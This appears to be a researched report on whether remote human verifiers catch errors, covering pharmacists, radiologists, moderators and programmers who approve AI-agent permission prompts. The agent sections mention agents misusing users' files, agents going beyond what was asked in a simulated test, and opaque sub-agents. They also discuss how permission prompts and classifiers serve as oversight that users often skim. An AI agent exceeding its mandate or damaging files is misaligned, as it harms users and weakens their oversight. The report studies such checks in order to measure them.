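# Does remote, high-throughput human verification catch errors?

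## What do remote verifiers do, and how can we tell whether they catch errors?

Human verification is a safeguard in which a person, the verifier, approves or rejects a piece of work before it takes effect. Hospitals use it for drug orders, social media companies use it for posts, and software firms have more recently applied it to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running commands or sending messages. The verifier often sits far from the work, sees it only on a screen, and has a queue to get through. Throughput, the number of items one verifier handles in an hour or a shift, ranges across these jobs from a handful an hour to nearly two hundred.

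Employers and the public mostly assume that remote verifiers stop most of the errors that reach them. This assumption is surprisingly hard to test, because the data organisations collect seldom measure the share of errors caught.

### An hour in each of four jobs

In American hospitals, a pharmacist checks almost every medication order before anyone gives the dose. The doctor's order appears in the pharmacist's queue, and the pharmacist compares the drug, dose, route and timing with the patient's record, then verifies the order or discusses it with the prescriber. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) explains that nurses cannot withdraw routine medicines from the ward's automated cabinets until the pharmacist has verified the order. The pharmacist can work remotely. *Telepharmacy Services* (Baldoni, Amenta and Ricci,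 2019) describes a hub in Fargo, North Dakota, where pharmacists reviewed prescriptions for 17 small rural hospitals. It also describes camera systems in France and Canada that let a distant pharmacist watch technicians mix cancer drugs.

The number of items a remote verifier can check in an hour depends on the kind of item. In *Pharmacist Remote Review of Medication Prescriptions for Appropriateness*, a pharmacist reviewing the medication records of children in intensive care needed 8.9 minutes per record, or six to seven records an hour. Checking a filled bottle is much faster. The pharmacist compares a reference photograph of the correct pill with a photograph of the bottle's contents, then presses accept or reject. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 30 pharmacists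 doing this task. Without AI help, the pharmacists typically looked at the bottle photograph for 0.8 seconds and the reference photograph for 0.44 seconds.

A pharmacist checking a photograph cannot tip the bottle to read a pill that lies face down. When a pharmacist reviews orders, the information usually missing is the patient's history. *Optimization of inpatient medication administration among persons with Parkinson's disease* says that a reviewer needs notes from clinic visits and telephone calls, and the dispensing records of outside pharmacies, to confirm what a patient was taking at home. Without these, a pharmacist can confirm that an order is plausible, but not that it matches what the patient was taking.

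A teleradiologist reads scans made at another hospital. Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks*, studied a German university department whose on-call radiologists read CT scans at night and on weekends for their own hospital and eight smaller ones. About twelve scans came in a day, roughly one for each hour on call, which is slow compared with the other jobs. For a remote scan, the radiologist had the images and a written request, could telephone the referring doctor or the technician, and wrote a preliminary report that a senior colleague proofread on the next regular day shift. The radiologist could not talk to the patient, and could not open earlier scans because the hospitals did not share an image archive. The Royal College of Radiologists, in its *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations*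 (2025), calls for remote readers in Britain to have both clinical documents and past imaging, and warns that teleradiologists at private companies may not know how the local hospital handles its patients. Some teleradiologists elsewhere write the final report themselves, according to *University-Based Teleradiology in the United States*.

A radiologist looks for disease in a patient rather than mistakes in someone's work, but the arithmetic below still applies if "error" means an abnormality that belongs in the report. The colleague who proofreads the report in the morning is a verifier in the full sense.

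Content moderators work at a very different pace. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India, and the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) puts their routine load at around 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, or about 190 an hour, with 15 to 20 seconds for each. A user or an algorithm has already flagged every item in the queue. The moderator leaves it up, takes it down, limits its reach or, at some companies, passes it to a specialist. Meta highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations on its reviewers' screens, and Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* describes controls for muting a video or blurring an image.

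Moderators often can't see the conversation around a post. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas write in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025) that the tools that build the queue tend to detach an item from its surroundings, and a joke between friends can then look exactly like abuse. Meta's *How review teams work* says reviewers get additional information "when necessary", but doesn't say who notices when it is. Volunteer moderators on Reddit can leave the queue to read the conversation, which moderators with 15 seconds per item can't do very often. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) reports that many volunteers still did this after Reddit built panels with context into the queue.

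The last of the four verifiers is a programmer who works with an AI agent and receives permission prompts, which are requests to approve a single action before the agent takes it. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a prompt appears before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The programmer can approve or refuse, and in many tools can also turn off prompts for that kind of command. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Taken literally, that is 360 decisions an hour on top of the programmer's other work. In the survey that followed, 47.7% of respondents said they read the requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. Programmers are also getting fewer prompts, because in August 2026 Anthropic began replacing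 them by default with an action classifier, a model that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it.

A prompt shows the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks like routine installation, but whoever approves it authorises any code in that script. Background work is even harder to follow. In an interview with Salerno and colleagues, one practitioner reported not really being able to perceive what sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent starts, were doing.

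### A queue of 10,000 items

Suppose 10,000 items pass through one of these queues and 100 of them contain an error. The base rate, meaning the share of items that contain an error before anyone checks them, is 1%. The catch rate (medical papers call it sensitivity) is the share of those 100 errors that the verifier stops. The false alarm rate is the share of the 9,900 sound items that the verifier wrongly stops. An escaped error is one that passes the check and takes effect. Accuracy is the share of all 10,000 decisions that were right.

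The table gives these numbers for five invented verifiers. Its last column, d′, measures how well the verifier tells errors from sound items.

| Verifier | Errors stopped | Escaped errors | Sound items stopped | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 99.0% | undefined |
| Sharp eye, reluctant to stop items | 31 | 69 | 61 | 31% | 0.6% | 98.7% | 2.0 |
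| Sharp eye, ready to stop items | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 84% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 2.0 |
| Weak eye, ready to stop items | 31 | 69 | 1,571 | 31% | 15.9% | 83.6% | 0.5 |
| Weak eye, stops most items | 84 | 16 | 6,845 | 84% | 69.1% | 31.4% | 0.5 |

Sound items outnumber errors 99 to 1, so a verifier who approves everything is 99% accurate but catches no errors. This is the highest accuracy in the table. Verifiers who check items score lower because even a small false alarm rate adds more wrong decisions than catching errors removes.

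Other figures that sound reassuring have the same defect. After the sharp but reluctant verifier has finished, only 0.7% of the approved items contain an error. A hospital could truthfully report that figure even though the verifier missed 69 of the 100 errors. The figure is low because it measures missed errors as a share of the approved items, and nearly all of the 10,000 items had no error to begin with.

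Approval rates also don't show whether verifiers catch errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Their catch rate could be 100%, if the 3% they refused were exactly the harmful actions, or zero, if they refused only harmless actions they disliked. Given how many prompts people see, the 97% suggests inattention, but we can't distinguish these cases without knowing what share of proposed actions were harmful. Chatterjee and colleagues report that the moderators in India must reach at least 95% accuracy. A moderator who left everything up would meet that target if fewer than one item in twenty broke the rules. Flagged posts presumably break the rules more often than that, but the target alone doesn't show how many violations moderators catch.

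### Poor eyesight or a reluctant hand

Two of the invented verifiers have the same catch rate, 31%, for quite different reasons. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for radar operators and perception experiments, gives a way to distinguish these reasons.

The theory runs as follows. Every item leaves the verifier with some degree of suspicion. Errors arouse more suspicion than sound items on average, but both vary, so that some sound items look odd and some errors look fine. Drawn as a graph, the suspicion from sound items forms one bell curve and the suspicion from errors forms another, further to the right, and the two overlap. The verifier has a decision threshold somewhere along this scale and stops whatever falls above it. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, counted in standard deviations.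 The simplest version assumes that the curves have equal spread, and then anyone who has both rates can calculate it:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes +1, 31% becomes −0.5, 16% becomes −1 and 0.6% becomes −2.5. The sharp but reluctant verifier has a d′ of −0.5 − (−2.5) = 2.0. The weak-eyed verifier, with the same catch rate, has a d′ of −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5. The verifier who approves everything has no calculable d′, because z has no finite value at 0%. This is appropriate, since a record with no refusals cannot show whether the verifier has excellent judgement or none.

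The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The reluctant verifier already sees most of the errors but lets them go. An employer can lower this person's threshold for refusing, for instance by making a refusal take one click instead of a telephone call, or by not punishing the delay. Catches then rise from 31 to 84, but the verifier also stops 1,571 sound items instead of 61. That is about nineteen needless stops for each error caught, which a hospital might accept for dangerous drugs. Under the same pressure, the weak-eyed verifier would have to stop 6,845 sound items, nearly seven in every ten, to reach 84 catches, and the work behind the queue would come to a halt. This verifier needs something that pushes the two curves apart, such as the earlier scans, the rest of the conversation, or a plain account of which files a command will delete. The blind spots in the four jobs are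 mostly limits on d′, and telling people to be more careful does not give them the missing information.

Reluctance to stop items isn't necessarily laziness either, because when 99 items in 100 are sound, a mildly suspicious item is still probably sound. For the sharp-eyed verifier, the most accurate threshold stops about 10 of the 100 errors in 10,000 items and about 5 sound items, for a score of 99.05%. An employer who rewards accuracy alone therefore rewards a capable verifier for letting nine errors in ten through. If a missed error does 99 times as much damage as a needless stop, the threshold that minimises total damage is much lower and catches 84 of the 100 errors. The right threshold therefore depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does.

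### Four ways of counting errors

All of this requires knowing which items contained errors. Nobody knows that in real queues, so organisations use one of four substitutes.

Voluntary reports are the easiest evidence to collect. Staff write down the mistakes they notice, and pharmacies also log near misses, which are mistakes found before the medicine reaches the patient. A near-miss log records the errors that were caught but not those that escaped, so it cannot provide a catch rate. The count rises when pharmacists catch more errors, but also when doctors make more or when staff record near misses more diligently. Reports of escaped errors undercount, especially errors that are hard to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In those where the user's awareness is clear, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately. This does not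 show that people usually notice, because users do not report damage they have not discovered. The reports in which the user never found out came from security researchers. Meta reviews problems in its content enforcement every week and asks whether a different outcome would have been better, but such a review can cover only the problems the company knows about.

Complaints and appeals reveal only mistakes that someone notices and reports. In content moderation, appeals reveal false alarms, because a user whose post was removed knows it and can appeal. The target of an abusive post that a moderator left up may not know that anyone made a decision. In medicine, complaints are more likely to reveal missed errors. A patient who received the wrong drug may complain, but one whose correct drug came an hour late because of a false alarm probably won't. Both kinds of mistake are undercounted by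 unknown and different amounts, so complaints and appeals can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

Blinded re-review can provide an estimate of the catch rate. A second person checks a random sample of approved and stopped items without knowing what the first person decided, but the second person also has a queue and can make mistakes. Suppose the second reader reviews everything handled by the sharp but reluctant verifier, who caught 31 of 100 errors. If the second reader agrees with those 31 catches and finds 80% of the 69 escaped errors, which is 55, the estimated catch rate is 31 out of 86, or 36%, slightly above the true 31%. But if the second reader also wrongly flags 1% of the sound items that the verifier approved, that adds 98 false misses and the estimate drops to 17%. When errors are rare, the reviewer's false alarms can easily outnumber the real misses, so someone has to adjudicate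 the disagreements. Samples also have to be large, since 500 of the approved items would contain only three or four escaped errors.

Much re-review is not blind. In the study by Storjohann and colleagues, the senior radiologists who proofread the on-call reports worked from the first report, and a reader who has just seen "no fracture" may be less likely to find one. The study measured the share of all reports that needed a change. That is useful for comparing remote with on-site reading, but a catch rate would have to be a share of all errors.

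An employer or researcher can solve the denominator problem by placing known errors in the queue and counting how many the verifier stops. This gives an exact catch rate for the seeded errors, but the rate applies to real errors only if the two are similar. They may not be, because testers can only plant the kinds of mistake they have thought of, and obvious mistakes inflate the result. Planting too many errors also inflates it, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the pill-checking trial by Tsai and colleagues, 24 of every 100 items were wrong, compared with an estimated 2.4 dispensing errors per 100 prescriptions in community pharmacies. Verifiers probably also try harder when they know someone is testing them. But a test can also underestimate the catch rate, since a paid participant has less to lose from a bad approval than someone guarding their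 own files.

Seeding also gives a false alarm rate if the experimenter records how verifiers judged the sound items. Anthropic planted dangerous commands among its testers' permission prompts but published a catch rate without a false alarm rate, so readers can't calculate d′. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond the user's request, and measured both how much of this overreach each permission system blocked and how many of the required actions still got done. Both measures are needed because the meaning of a low score on the first depends on the second.

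## Do pharmacists checking from a distance catch as many errors as those on site?

Pharmacy is a good test of whether distance matters, because pharmacists do much the same check remotely as on site. Remote checking takes three main forms. In a rural telepharmacy, a technician fills prescriptions in a shop that has no pharmacist, and a pharmacist in another town inspects the work by video before the patient gets the medicine. In after-hours order review, a remote pharmacist clears a hospital's drug orders while its own pharmacy is closed. Image-based checking is common for compounded medicines (drugs that a pharmacy mixes itself, such as infusions for cancer patients). The pharmacist approves photographs and measurements of the mixing instead of standing at the bench.

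Researchers have studied all of these and mostly conclude that distance does little or no harm. That may well be true, but the studies are weaker evidence for it than their conclusions suggest.

### Rural pharmacies without a pharmacist

In 2000, North Dakota's pharmacy board found that more than 26 rural pharmacies had recently closed. Three years later, it adopted permanent rules that let a pharmacy operate with only a registered technician on site. Pharmacy Times' *Telepharmacy Bringing the Most Accessible Health Care Provider to Rural Areas* describes an owner who supervised two such pharmacies, 56 and 95 miles away, through cameras near the filling counters.

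Friesner, Scott and colleagues (2011), in *Do remote community telepharmacies have higher medication error rates*, compared 14 of these remote sites with 8 ordinary pharmacies from January 2005 to September 2008. Staff used a web form, which took about 30 seconds to fill in, to log the mistakes they noticed and mark whether each was a near miss or had reached the patient. A follow-up, summarised in Pharmacy Times' *Rural Telepharmacies Do Not Have Higher Error Rates* (2012), compared the same remote figures with those of ten central pharmacies, whose pharmacists supervise the remote sites.

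| | Remote sites | Comparison pharmacies | Supervising pharmacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 47,078 | 123,346 | 62,480 |
| Recorded mistakes | 631 (1.3%) | 1,002 (0.8%) | 895 (1.4%) |
| Stopped before the patient | 553 | 877 | 723 |
| Reached the patient | 78 | 125 | 172 |
| Share of known mistakes stopped | 88% | 88% | 81% |
| Known escaped errors per 10,000 prescriptions | 17 | 10 | 28 |

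The figure of 877 comes from the full results of the 2011 paper. Its abstract gives 887, but the yearly counts add up to 877, and 887 plus 125 is 1,012, ten more than the recorded total.

Taken at face value, the first two columns show that remote sites made more mistakes and caught the same share of them. As a result, 17 known errors per 10,000 prescriptions escaped at remote sites, compared with 10 at comparison sites. (The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's summary of Friesner and colleagues reverses the finding, giving telepharmacies the lower error rate.) The largest excess was in picking the wrong strength while filling the bottle, which remote staff did about 20 times per 10,000 prescriptions and comparison staff about twice. However, remote staff entered the wrong refill information only about half as often. A pharmacist in the room may prevent some mistakes by being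 there to answer questions, a benefit that catch rates don't measure.

The paper also records where each mistake was caught. The pharmacist's final check caught 58% of known mistakes at remote sites (367 of 631) and 69% at comparison pharmacies (691 of 1,002). Part of this gap arises because the totals include mistakes that colleagues had already corrected, and colleagues caught a larger share at the remote sites, so not all of the gap can be attributed to checking by camera. Partner checks caught 10% of known mistakes at remote sites and 3.5% at comparison pharmacies, and staff caught another 6% and 4% during filling.

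A fairer figure counts only the mistakes that were still there when the pharmacist looked. If we leave out the earlier catches and those logged as "other", the final check caught 367 of 484 known mistakes (76%) at remote sites and 691 of 858 (81%) at comparison pharmacies. These figures assume that the partner checked before the pharmacist. If the partner checked afterwards, they are 67% and 77%. So a gap of five to ten percentage points remains. It could be due to the camera or to the mix of mistakes, since the remote pharmacists had far more filling errors to find. The remote sites then caught another 22 mistakes at delivery, against 5 at the comparison pharmacies, which helps explain why the totals are level.

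### How far to trust the 88%

These percentages cover only the mistakes that somebody wrote down, so none of them is a true catch rate. Friesner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an observer inspected prescriptions at 50 American pharmacies and found dispensing errors in 1.7% of the prescriptions. If the same share of the comparison pharmacies' prescriptions had gone out wrong, about 2,100 errors would have escaped instead of 125, and the 877 near misses would mean a catch rate of about 30%. This is a stress test rather than an estimate, because an observer counts every deviation from the prescription, including ones no patient would notice, and the staff presumably failed to log many near misses too. But it shows how much the 88% depends on patients spotting and reporting mistakes. Friesner and colleagues also cite a hospital study in which voluntary reports picked up only 4%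 of 617 adverse drug events.

They answer that underreporting probably affected both groups alike and so cancels out of the comparison. This is reasonable, but the paper's own numbers make it hard to rely on. A typical remote site filled 40 to 100 prescriptions a day. At 40 a day for 250 days a year, the eight sites that joined at the start would have filled about 300,000 in 45 months, but all 14 together recorded 47,078. The comparison pharmacies also recorded too few. At 75 a day, the low end of their usual range, eight of them would have filled about 560,000 prescriptions, more than four times the number recorded for that group. The paper doesn't explain the gap. Most likely many pharmacies reported for only part of the period, in which case nobody can tell whether prescriptions and mistakes went unreported in the same proportion.

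The matching 88% is also partly a coincidence of averaging over years with different results. In the two middle years, the comparison pharmacies stopped 90% of their known mistakes and the remote sites stopped 85%. In the last year, the comparison pharmacies stopped 73% and the remote sites 83%. The comparison pharmacies' recorded prescriptions fell by 60% that year, from 43,611 to 17,472, while the number of errors that reached their patients hardly changed, going from 38 to 35, so something about the reporting probably changed.

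The 2012 follow-up compares the same remote sites with their supervising pharmacies. The remote sites had 17 known escaped errors per 10,000 prescriptions, and the supervising pharmacies had 28. Supervising pharmacists serve customers at the counter while watching a second shop on a screen, and this may lead to more errors at the counter. The supervising pharmacies may also have logged complaints more diligently. The counts are consistent with both explanations. The claim in the Pharmacy Times title depends on the choice of comparison, because the earlier paper used a different comparison group and found a higher rate at the remote sites.

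Many of these towns, though, could not have had an ordinary pharmacy instead. New England, the town 95 miles from its supervising pharmacist, had gone ten years without a pharmacy. According to North Dakota State University, the project restored, kept or established pharmacy services for about 80,000 rural residents. Without it, they would have had to drive to another town or order by post, so the relevant comparison is with the errors in those prescriptions, plus the harm from medicines that people never collected. The North Dakota studies measured neither. Having a pharmacy could easily be worth a few extra known errors per 10,000 prescriptions to such a town, but the same figures are a reason for caution in a town that is thinking of replacing its on-site pharmacist with one who checks by camera.

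### Hospital orders at night

For hospital orders, it is even more important to consider what would happen without a remote pharmacist. When a small hospital's pharmacy closes for the night, nurses take medicines from an automated cabinet on the ward, or a supervisor fetches them from the pharmacy. A pharmacist may review the order the next morning, after the patient has had the dose. In 2011, pharmacists did not review orders after hours at 37% of American hospitals, according to a survey cited in *Evaluating the impact of telepharmacy* (Schneider, 2013).

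Schneider studied three small Californian hospitals before and after they hired PipelineRx, a company whose pharmacists review orders remotely. Pharmacists' interventions, which include changing an order, querying it and giving advice, rose from 15 to 98 a week.

This comparison is between remote review and almost no review. The 15 earlier interventions came from telephone calls to pharmacists at home and from orders they reviewed the next morning. A hospital that put its own pharmacist on the night shift might have seen the same rise or a bigger one. Schneider also counted interventions differently in the two periods, asking the hospitals' pharmacists about one week before remote review began and using four weeks of the vendor's own records afterward.

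Not every intervention catches an error. Of the 392 that the vendor logged over four weeks, 74 were consultations and 81 concerned the hospital's list of approved or preferred drugs. Excluding those leaves about 59 a week, which is still four times the old figure. The remaining interventions include plainly useful catches, with 57 over a dose and 43 over an allergy.

Schneider also reviewed the charts of patients who had received high-risk medicines through overrides, in which a nurse gets a medicine before any pharmacist has reviewed the order. The errors found in these charts fell from 37 to 5, but the remote pharmacists had not checked these doses in either period, so they can't have caused the fall by catching mistakes in them. Part of the fall came from fewer overrides, since the number of high-risk ones dropped from 228 to 123 in two weeks. The error rate among them also fell, from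 about 16% to 4%, perhaps because nurses kept overrides for simpler cases once they had someone to ask. Nurses still made 1,527 overrides of all kinds in the two weeks after the service began, down from 2,361, and remote pharmacists had no chance to catch errors in those orders before the nurse got the medicine.

In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, pharmacists screened 2,378 orders and identified 97 errors, about four per hundred orders, according to Pharmacy Times' *Study Suggests Telepharmacy Viable for Rural Hospitals*. They also checked 65 medicines over video and found two of the wrong strength. There is no count of the errors they missed. Gaunt (2012), in *Medication Errors*, collected 519 reports of errors that seem to have happened while a Pennsylvania hospital's pharmacy was closed, but such reports don't include the number of orders that went through safely in the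 same hours.

This evidence is probably enough for a hospital that must choose between a remote pharmacist and none, since someone who finds dozens of wrong doses and allergy conflicts in a month is worth having. A hospital that wants to move an existing night pharmacist off site needs a study that sends the same orders to both remote and on-site pharmacists, and nobody seems to have published one. *Obtaining medication histories via telepharmacy* is the closest study, but it tested a related task. An Australian pharmacist asked patients what they were taking, both by telephone and in person, and the two histories agreed on almost all the medicines. That is encouraging for remote reviewers who have time to phone the patient, but the same pharmacist took both histories, so memory may have increased the agreement.

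### Photographs of mixed medicines

In *Evaluation of telepharmacy and the use of a gravimetric technology–assisted workflow system*, Jean, Francart and colleagues (2020) came closer to a fair test, using compounded products at four pharmacy locations over 90 days. A pharmacist at the site where staff had mixed the product also checked every product that a remote pharmacist checked, so the mix of errors was the same for both, which was not possible in the North Dakota comparison. The number of errors found did not differ significantly between the two checks (P = 0.177), and Jean and colleagues concluded that there was no difference in accuracy and safety.

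The P value doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It means if the two checks were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time. How reassuring the result is depends on how many faulty products the pharmacists checked, because only those can show how well they catch errors.

Suppose 40 of 5,000 products are faulty. The local pharmacist catches 36 of them, the remote pharmacist catches 30, and both catch 27 of the same ones. The remote pharmacist therefore misses 10 errors, two and a half times as many as the 4 the local pharmacist misses. But they disagree about only 12 faulty products, nine that only the local pharmacist caught and three that only the remote pharmacist caught. A standard test on a nine-to-three split gives P = 0.15, so a trial of this size could easily miss a difference that hospitals would care about.

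Like blinded re-review, double checking can give an estimate of the catch rate. In the example, the remote pharmacist caught 27 of the 36 errors that the local pharmacist found, or 75%. The true rate would probably be lower, because some errors are hard for anyone to catch. The overlap between the two checks is therefore more informative than the P value.

Faulty products are probably scarce in such a trial because software stops many of them before the pharmacist sees the photographs. Pharmacy Purchasing & Products describes the process at the University of North Carolina's medical center, where the technician scans the bar code of each ingredient, a scale weighs the preparation, and a camera records the steps. In one case somebody had put vials of a cancer drug at twice the usual concentration in with the normal stock, and the scan caught this before mixing continued. *Evaluating An Automated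 Compounding Workflow Software for Safety and Efficiency* cites a 2016 study in which weighing caught 797 deviations in 11,874 preparations before the drug went into the infusion bag, and the final weighing found none left. If remote checking works well here, the scale and the scanner may be much of the reason, and the result wouldn't carry over to a remote pharmacist who has only a picture.

Abbasi and Franz (2024), in *Assessment of technology-assisted technician verification of compounded intravenous sterile preparations*, tested whether trained technicians could replace pharmacists in checking these preparations. A second person, always a pharmacist, re-checked 4,000 doses for each group. The pharmacists had made 16 wrong decisions (99.600% accuracy) and the technicians 17 (99.575%). These percentages measure how many of all decisions were right, not how many errors were caught. Even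 with 4,000 doses in each group, the confidence interval allows for technicians being 0.31 percentage points less accurate than pharmacists, which would mean about 12 more wrong decisions per 4,000 doses.

Jean and colleagues did find that local pharmacists took significantly less time per review. In return, the hospitals gained flexibility, as remote pharmacists checked 30% of the products in the trial, and the estimated saving was about $24,000 a year. After the trial, more staff than before agreed that the remote process was safe, but fewer agreed that it was accurate or timely. Some of the extra time may depend on how a hospital arranges the work. *Impact of technology-assisted versus manual sterile compounding on safety and efficiency*, from a Canadian community hospital, points out that live video interrupts the pharmacist, while photographs can wait for a convenient moment.

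### A measured catch rate for photographs of pills

The eye-tracking experiment by Tsai and colleagues also measured a catch rate for filled pill bottles, by recording whether 30 pharmacists accepted or rejected each one. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Working from photographs and without AI advice, the pharmacists rejected 81.2% of the wrong fills (the catch rate) and 5.4% of the right ones (the false alarm rate). Their d′ was about 2.5, higher than that of any of the five invented verifiers. In a queue of 10,000 bottles with 100 errors, verifiers like these would stop 81 errors, miss 19 and send back about 535 correctly filled bottles. The catch rate at work might be lower, since wrong fills are much rarer there.

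Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, ran a similar task with 50 pharmacists. They were studying trust, but their counts allow a rough second estimate. In one condition, pharmacists saw the software's judgement only after they had made their own decision, and only if the two disagreed. Of 1,045 wrong fills that the software had identified correctly, pharmacists rejected 950 (91%) at the first attempt. These may have been the easier cases, and, unlike at work, the pharmacists learned after each bottle whether they had been right.

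*Community Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Telemedicine-Enabled Medication Dispensing in Jordan*, a survey, found that 89% of pharmacists agreed that remote dispensing could increase medication errors if it lacked safeguards. Their opinion can't establish whether pharmacists miss more errors when checking remotely, and neither can the pill experiments, because nobody in them checked a physical bottle. Most pharmacists still check physical bottles at work, according to Tsai and colleagues, although the industry is moving towards images. Without a comparison group that handled the bottles, we can't tell whether the pharmacists missed 19% of the wrong fills because they were looking at photographs or because people miss about that many anyway.

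## Do radiologists reading from a distance miss more?

Radiology is a better test of distance than pharmacy because hospitals often have a second radiologist re-read the same scan. In the largest British audit, reports from outsourcing companies contained serious errors almost three times as often as reports from the hospitals' own senior radiologists. But German radiologists who read scans both for their own hospital and for distant ones did equally well on both, so distance itself is probably not the main problem. Outsourced readers often lack the patient's earlier scans and notes, work outside their specialty and never meet the surgeon. These are more plausible causes, although nobody has measured how much each one matters.

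### What an outsourced reader has to work with

British hospitals turned to outsourcing because the number of scans grew much faster than the number of radiologists. By 2023, more than 83% of British radiology departments were sending work to outside companies, according to a census cited in *Accuracy of Outsourced Radiology Reports in Emergency Surgical Care* (Obayi, Barghash and colleagues, 2024).

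AuntMinnie's *Outsourced CT reads reliable even for emergency department* (2013) describes how University College Hospital in London used an outside company to read its emergency scans at night. Radiologists at the company's British office read them from 7 to 9 p.m., then colleagues in Australia, where it was daytime, took over until 8 a.m. The company had an hour to return each report. The hospital sent earlier scans and clinical information with the new images, and the reader could telephone the referring doctor.

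Many outsourced readers apparently get less information than on-site radiologists. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Audit finds high discrepancy rate in teleradiologists' reports*, David Howlett, the radiologist who led the British audit, says that teleradiologists lack patient records, earlier scans and supporting information from clinicians. One company, Telemedicine Clinic, disputes this for its own service. Its medical adviser writes in AuntMinnieEurope's *Teleradiologist responds to audit of CT reports* that the company has rules to make earlier images available. He attributes some discrepancies to very junior doctors who phone in requests without the relevant facts.

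Earlier scans help because they show what has changed. One of the London patients was an 80-year-old woman with liver failure. Her previous scan showed that the coeliac trunk, an artery that supplies the liver and stomach, was open. The company's reader missed a clot that filled about 3 cm of it on the new scan. The hospital's practice was to send earlier scans, so having them doesn't guarantee that a reader will notice a change.

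Talking with the surgeon can also change the patient's care. *Discrepancy Rates in Acute Abdominal CT* (Redman, Ntampakis and colleagues, 2024) cites a North American study in which talking to a radiologist in person changed the surgeon's view of the diagnosis in 43 of 100 cases. Some of those conversations could happen by telephone, but in the survey *Radiology Access in Rural Germany*, the doctors who order scans worried more than radiologists did about poor communication with teleradiologists, while radiologists worried more about technical failures.

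An outsourced reader may also never learn that a report was wrong. Telemedicine Clinic has other radiologists check a sample of its reports, but it acknowledges that these checks can't take account of what surgeons later found.

### The British audit

Howlett and colleagues (2017) invited 188 radiology departments to take part, and 109 did. They asked each department for data on 25 consecutive patients who had an emergency abdominal CT outside working hours and then open abdominal surgery, and 25 who had the scan but not the surgery. The scans dated from January 2013 onwards and covered 4,931 patients.

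A consultant (a fully qualified senior doctor) at each hospital re-read the scans. These auditors were instructed to look at the images first, without knowing the original report, who wrote it or what the surgeons found, and then to compare. They recorded a major discrepancy if the difference changed, or could have changed, the diagnosis or treatment.

| Who wrote the first report | Reports | Major discrepancies, all patients | No open surgery | Open surgery | Report matched what surgeons found |
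|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site consultant | 2,734 | 3.1% | 2.4% | 3.9% | 88.9% |
| On-site trainee | 1,769 | 4.6% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 83.7% |
| Off-site radiologist | 391 | 8.7% | 5.2% | 12.7% | 78.9% |

In the audit's table, off-site reporters had 2.81 times the risk of on-site consultants (confidence interval 1.75 to 4.51). The text mistakenly describes this as a risk 181% higher "than registrars", who are the trainees. Off-site reporters had about 1.9 times the trainees' risk, which is still striking because most off-site reporters were as senior as the on-site consultants.

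These percentages are shares of all reports, not of all abnormalities, so they aren't catch rates. They also combine different kinds of mistakes. Of the 204 major discrepancies, the auditors classed 65 as missed abnormalities, 74 as wrong diagnoses, 21 as false alarms and 20 as reports too vague to be useful, and left 24 unclassified. The published results don't break these categories down by type of reporter, so we can't tell whether off-site reporters missed more abnormalities, even though their reports were wrong more often.

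The gap is too large to be due to chance, even though there were only 34 major discrepancies in the 391 off-site reports. Bias is a more serious worry. The auditors worked at the hospitals that had received the reports, so they were judging their own colleagues against outsiders. They first read each scan blind, but they could see the report when they decided whether a difference was major or minor, and some outsourced reports were probably easy to recognise. Howlett also told AuntMinnieEurope that the audit began after radiologists complained about errors in outsourced reports.

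The last column of the table partly protects against this, because the surgeons' findings didn't depend on how an auditor read the scan, although an auditor still decided whether the report matched those findings. The three groups rank in the same order in that column.

Specialty explains little of the gap. On-site consultants who specialised in the digestive system had about 28% fewer major discrepancies than their colleagues, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They wrote about 30% of the on-site consultants' reports. If their colleagues had written those reports instead, the on-site rate would have been roughly 3.4% rather than 3.1%, so a lack of such specialists can't account for the companies' 8.7%.

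The hour and the workload might explain more. All the scans came from evenings, nights and weekends, but the audit didn't compare reporters hour by hour, and the companies may have read more of the scans from the middle of the night. Howlett says off-site reporters are often the same people as on-site ones, doing outsourced work at night or on weekends on top of a day job. If so, they are unlikely to be worse radiologists, but they may well be more tired. The audit also didn't measure how many scans each reporter had to read.

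### What a second look caught

On-site consultants had already written addenda to about a quarter of the reports. An addendum is a supplementary report that can correct the first. These consultants were verifiers, and the audit allows an estimate of their catch rate.

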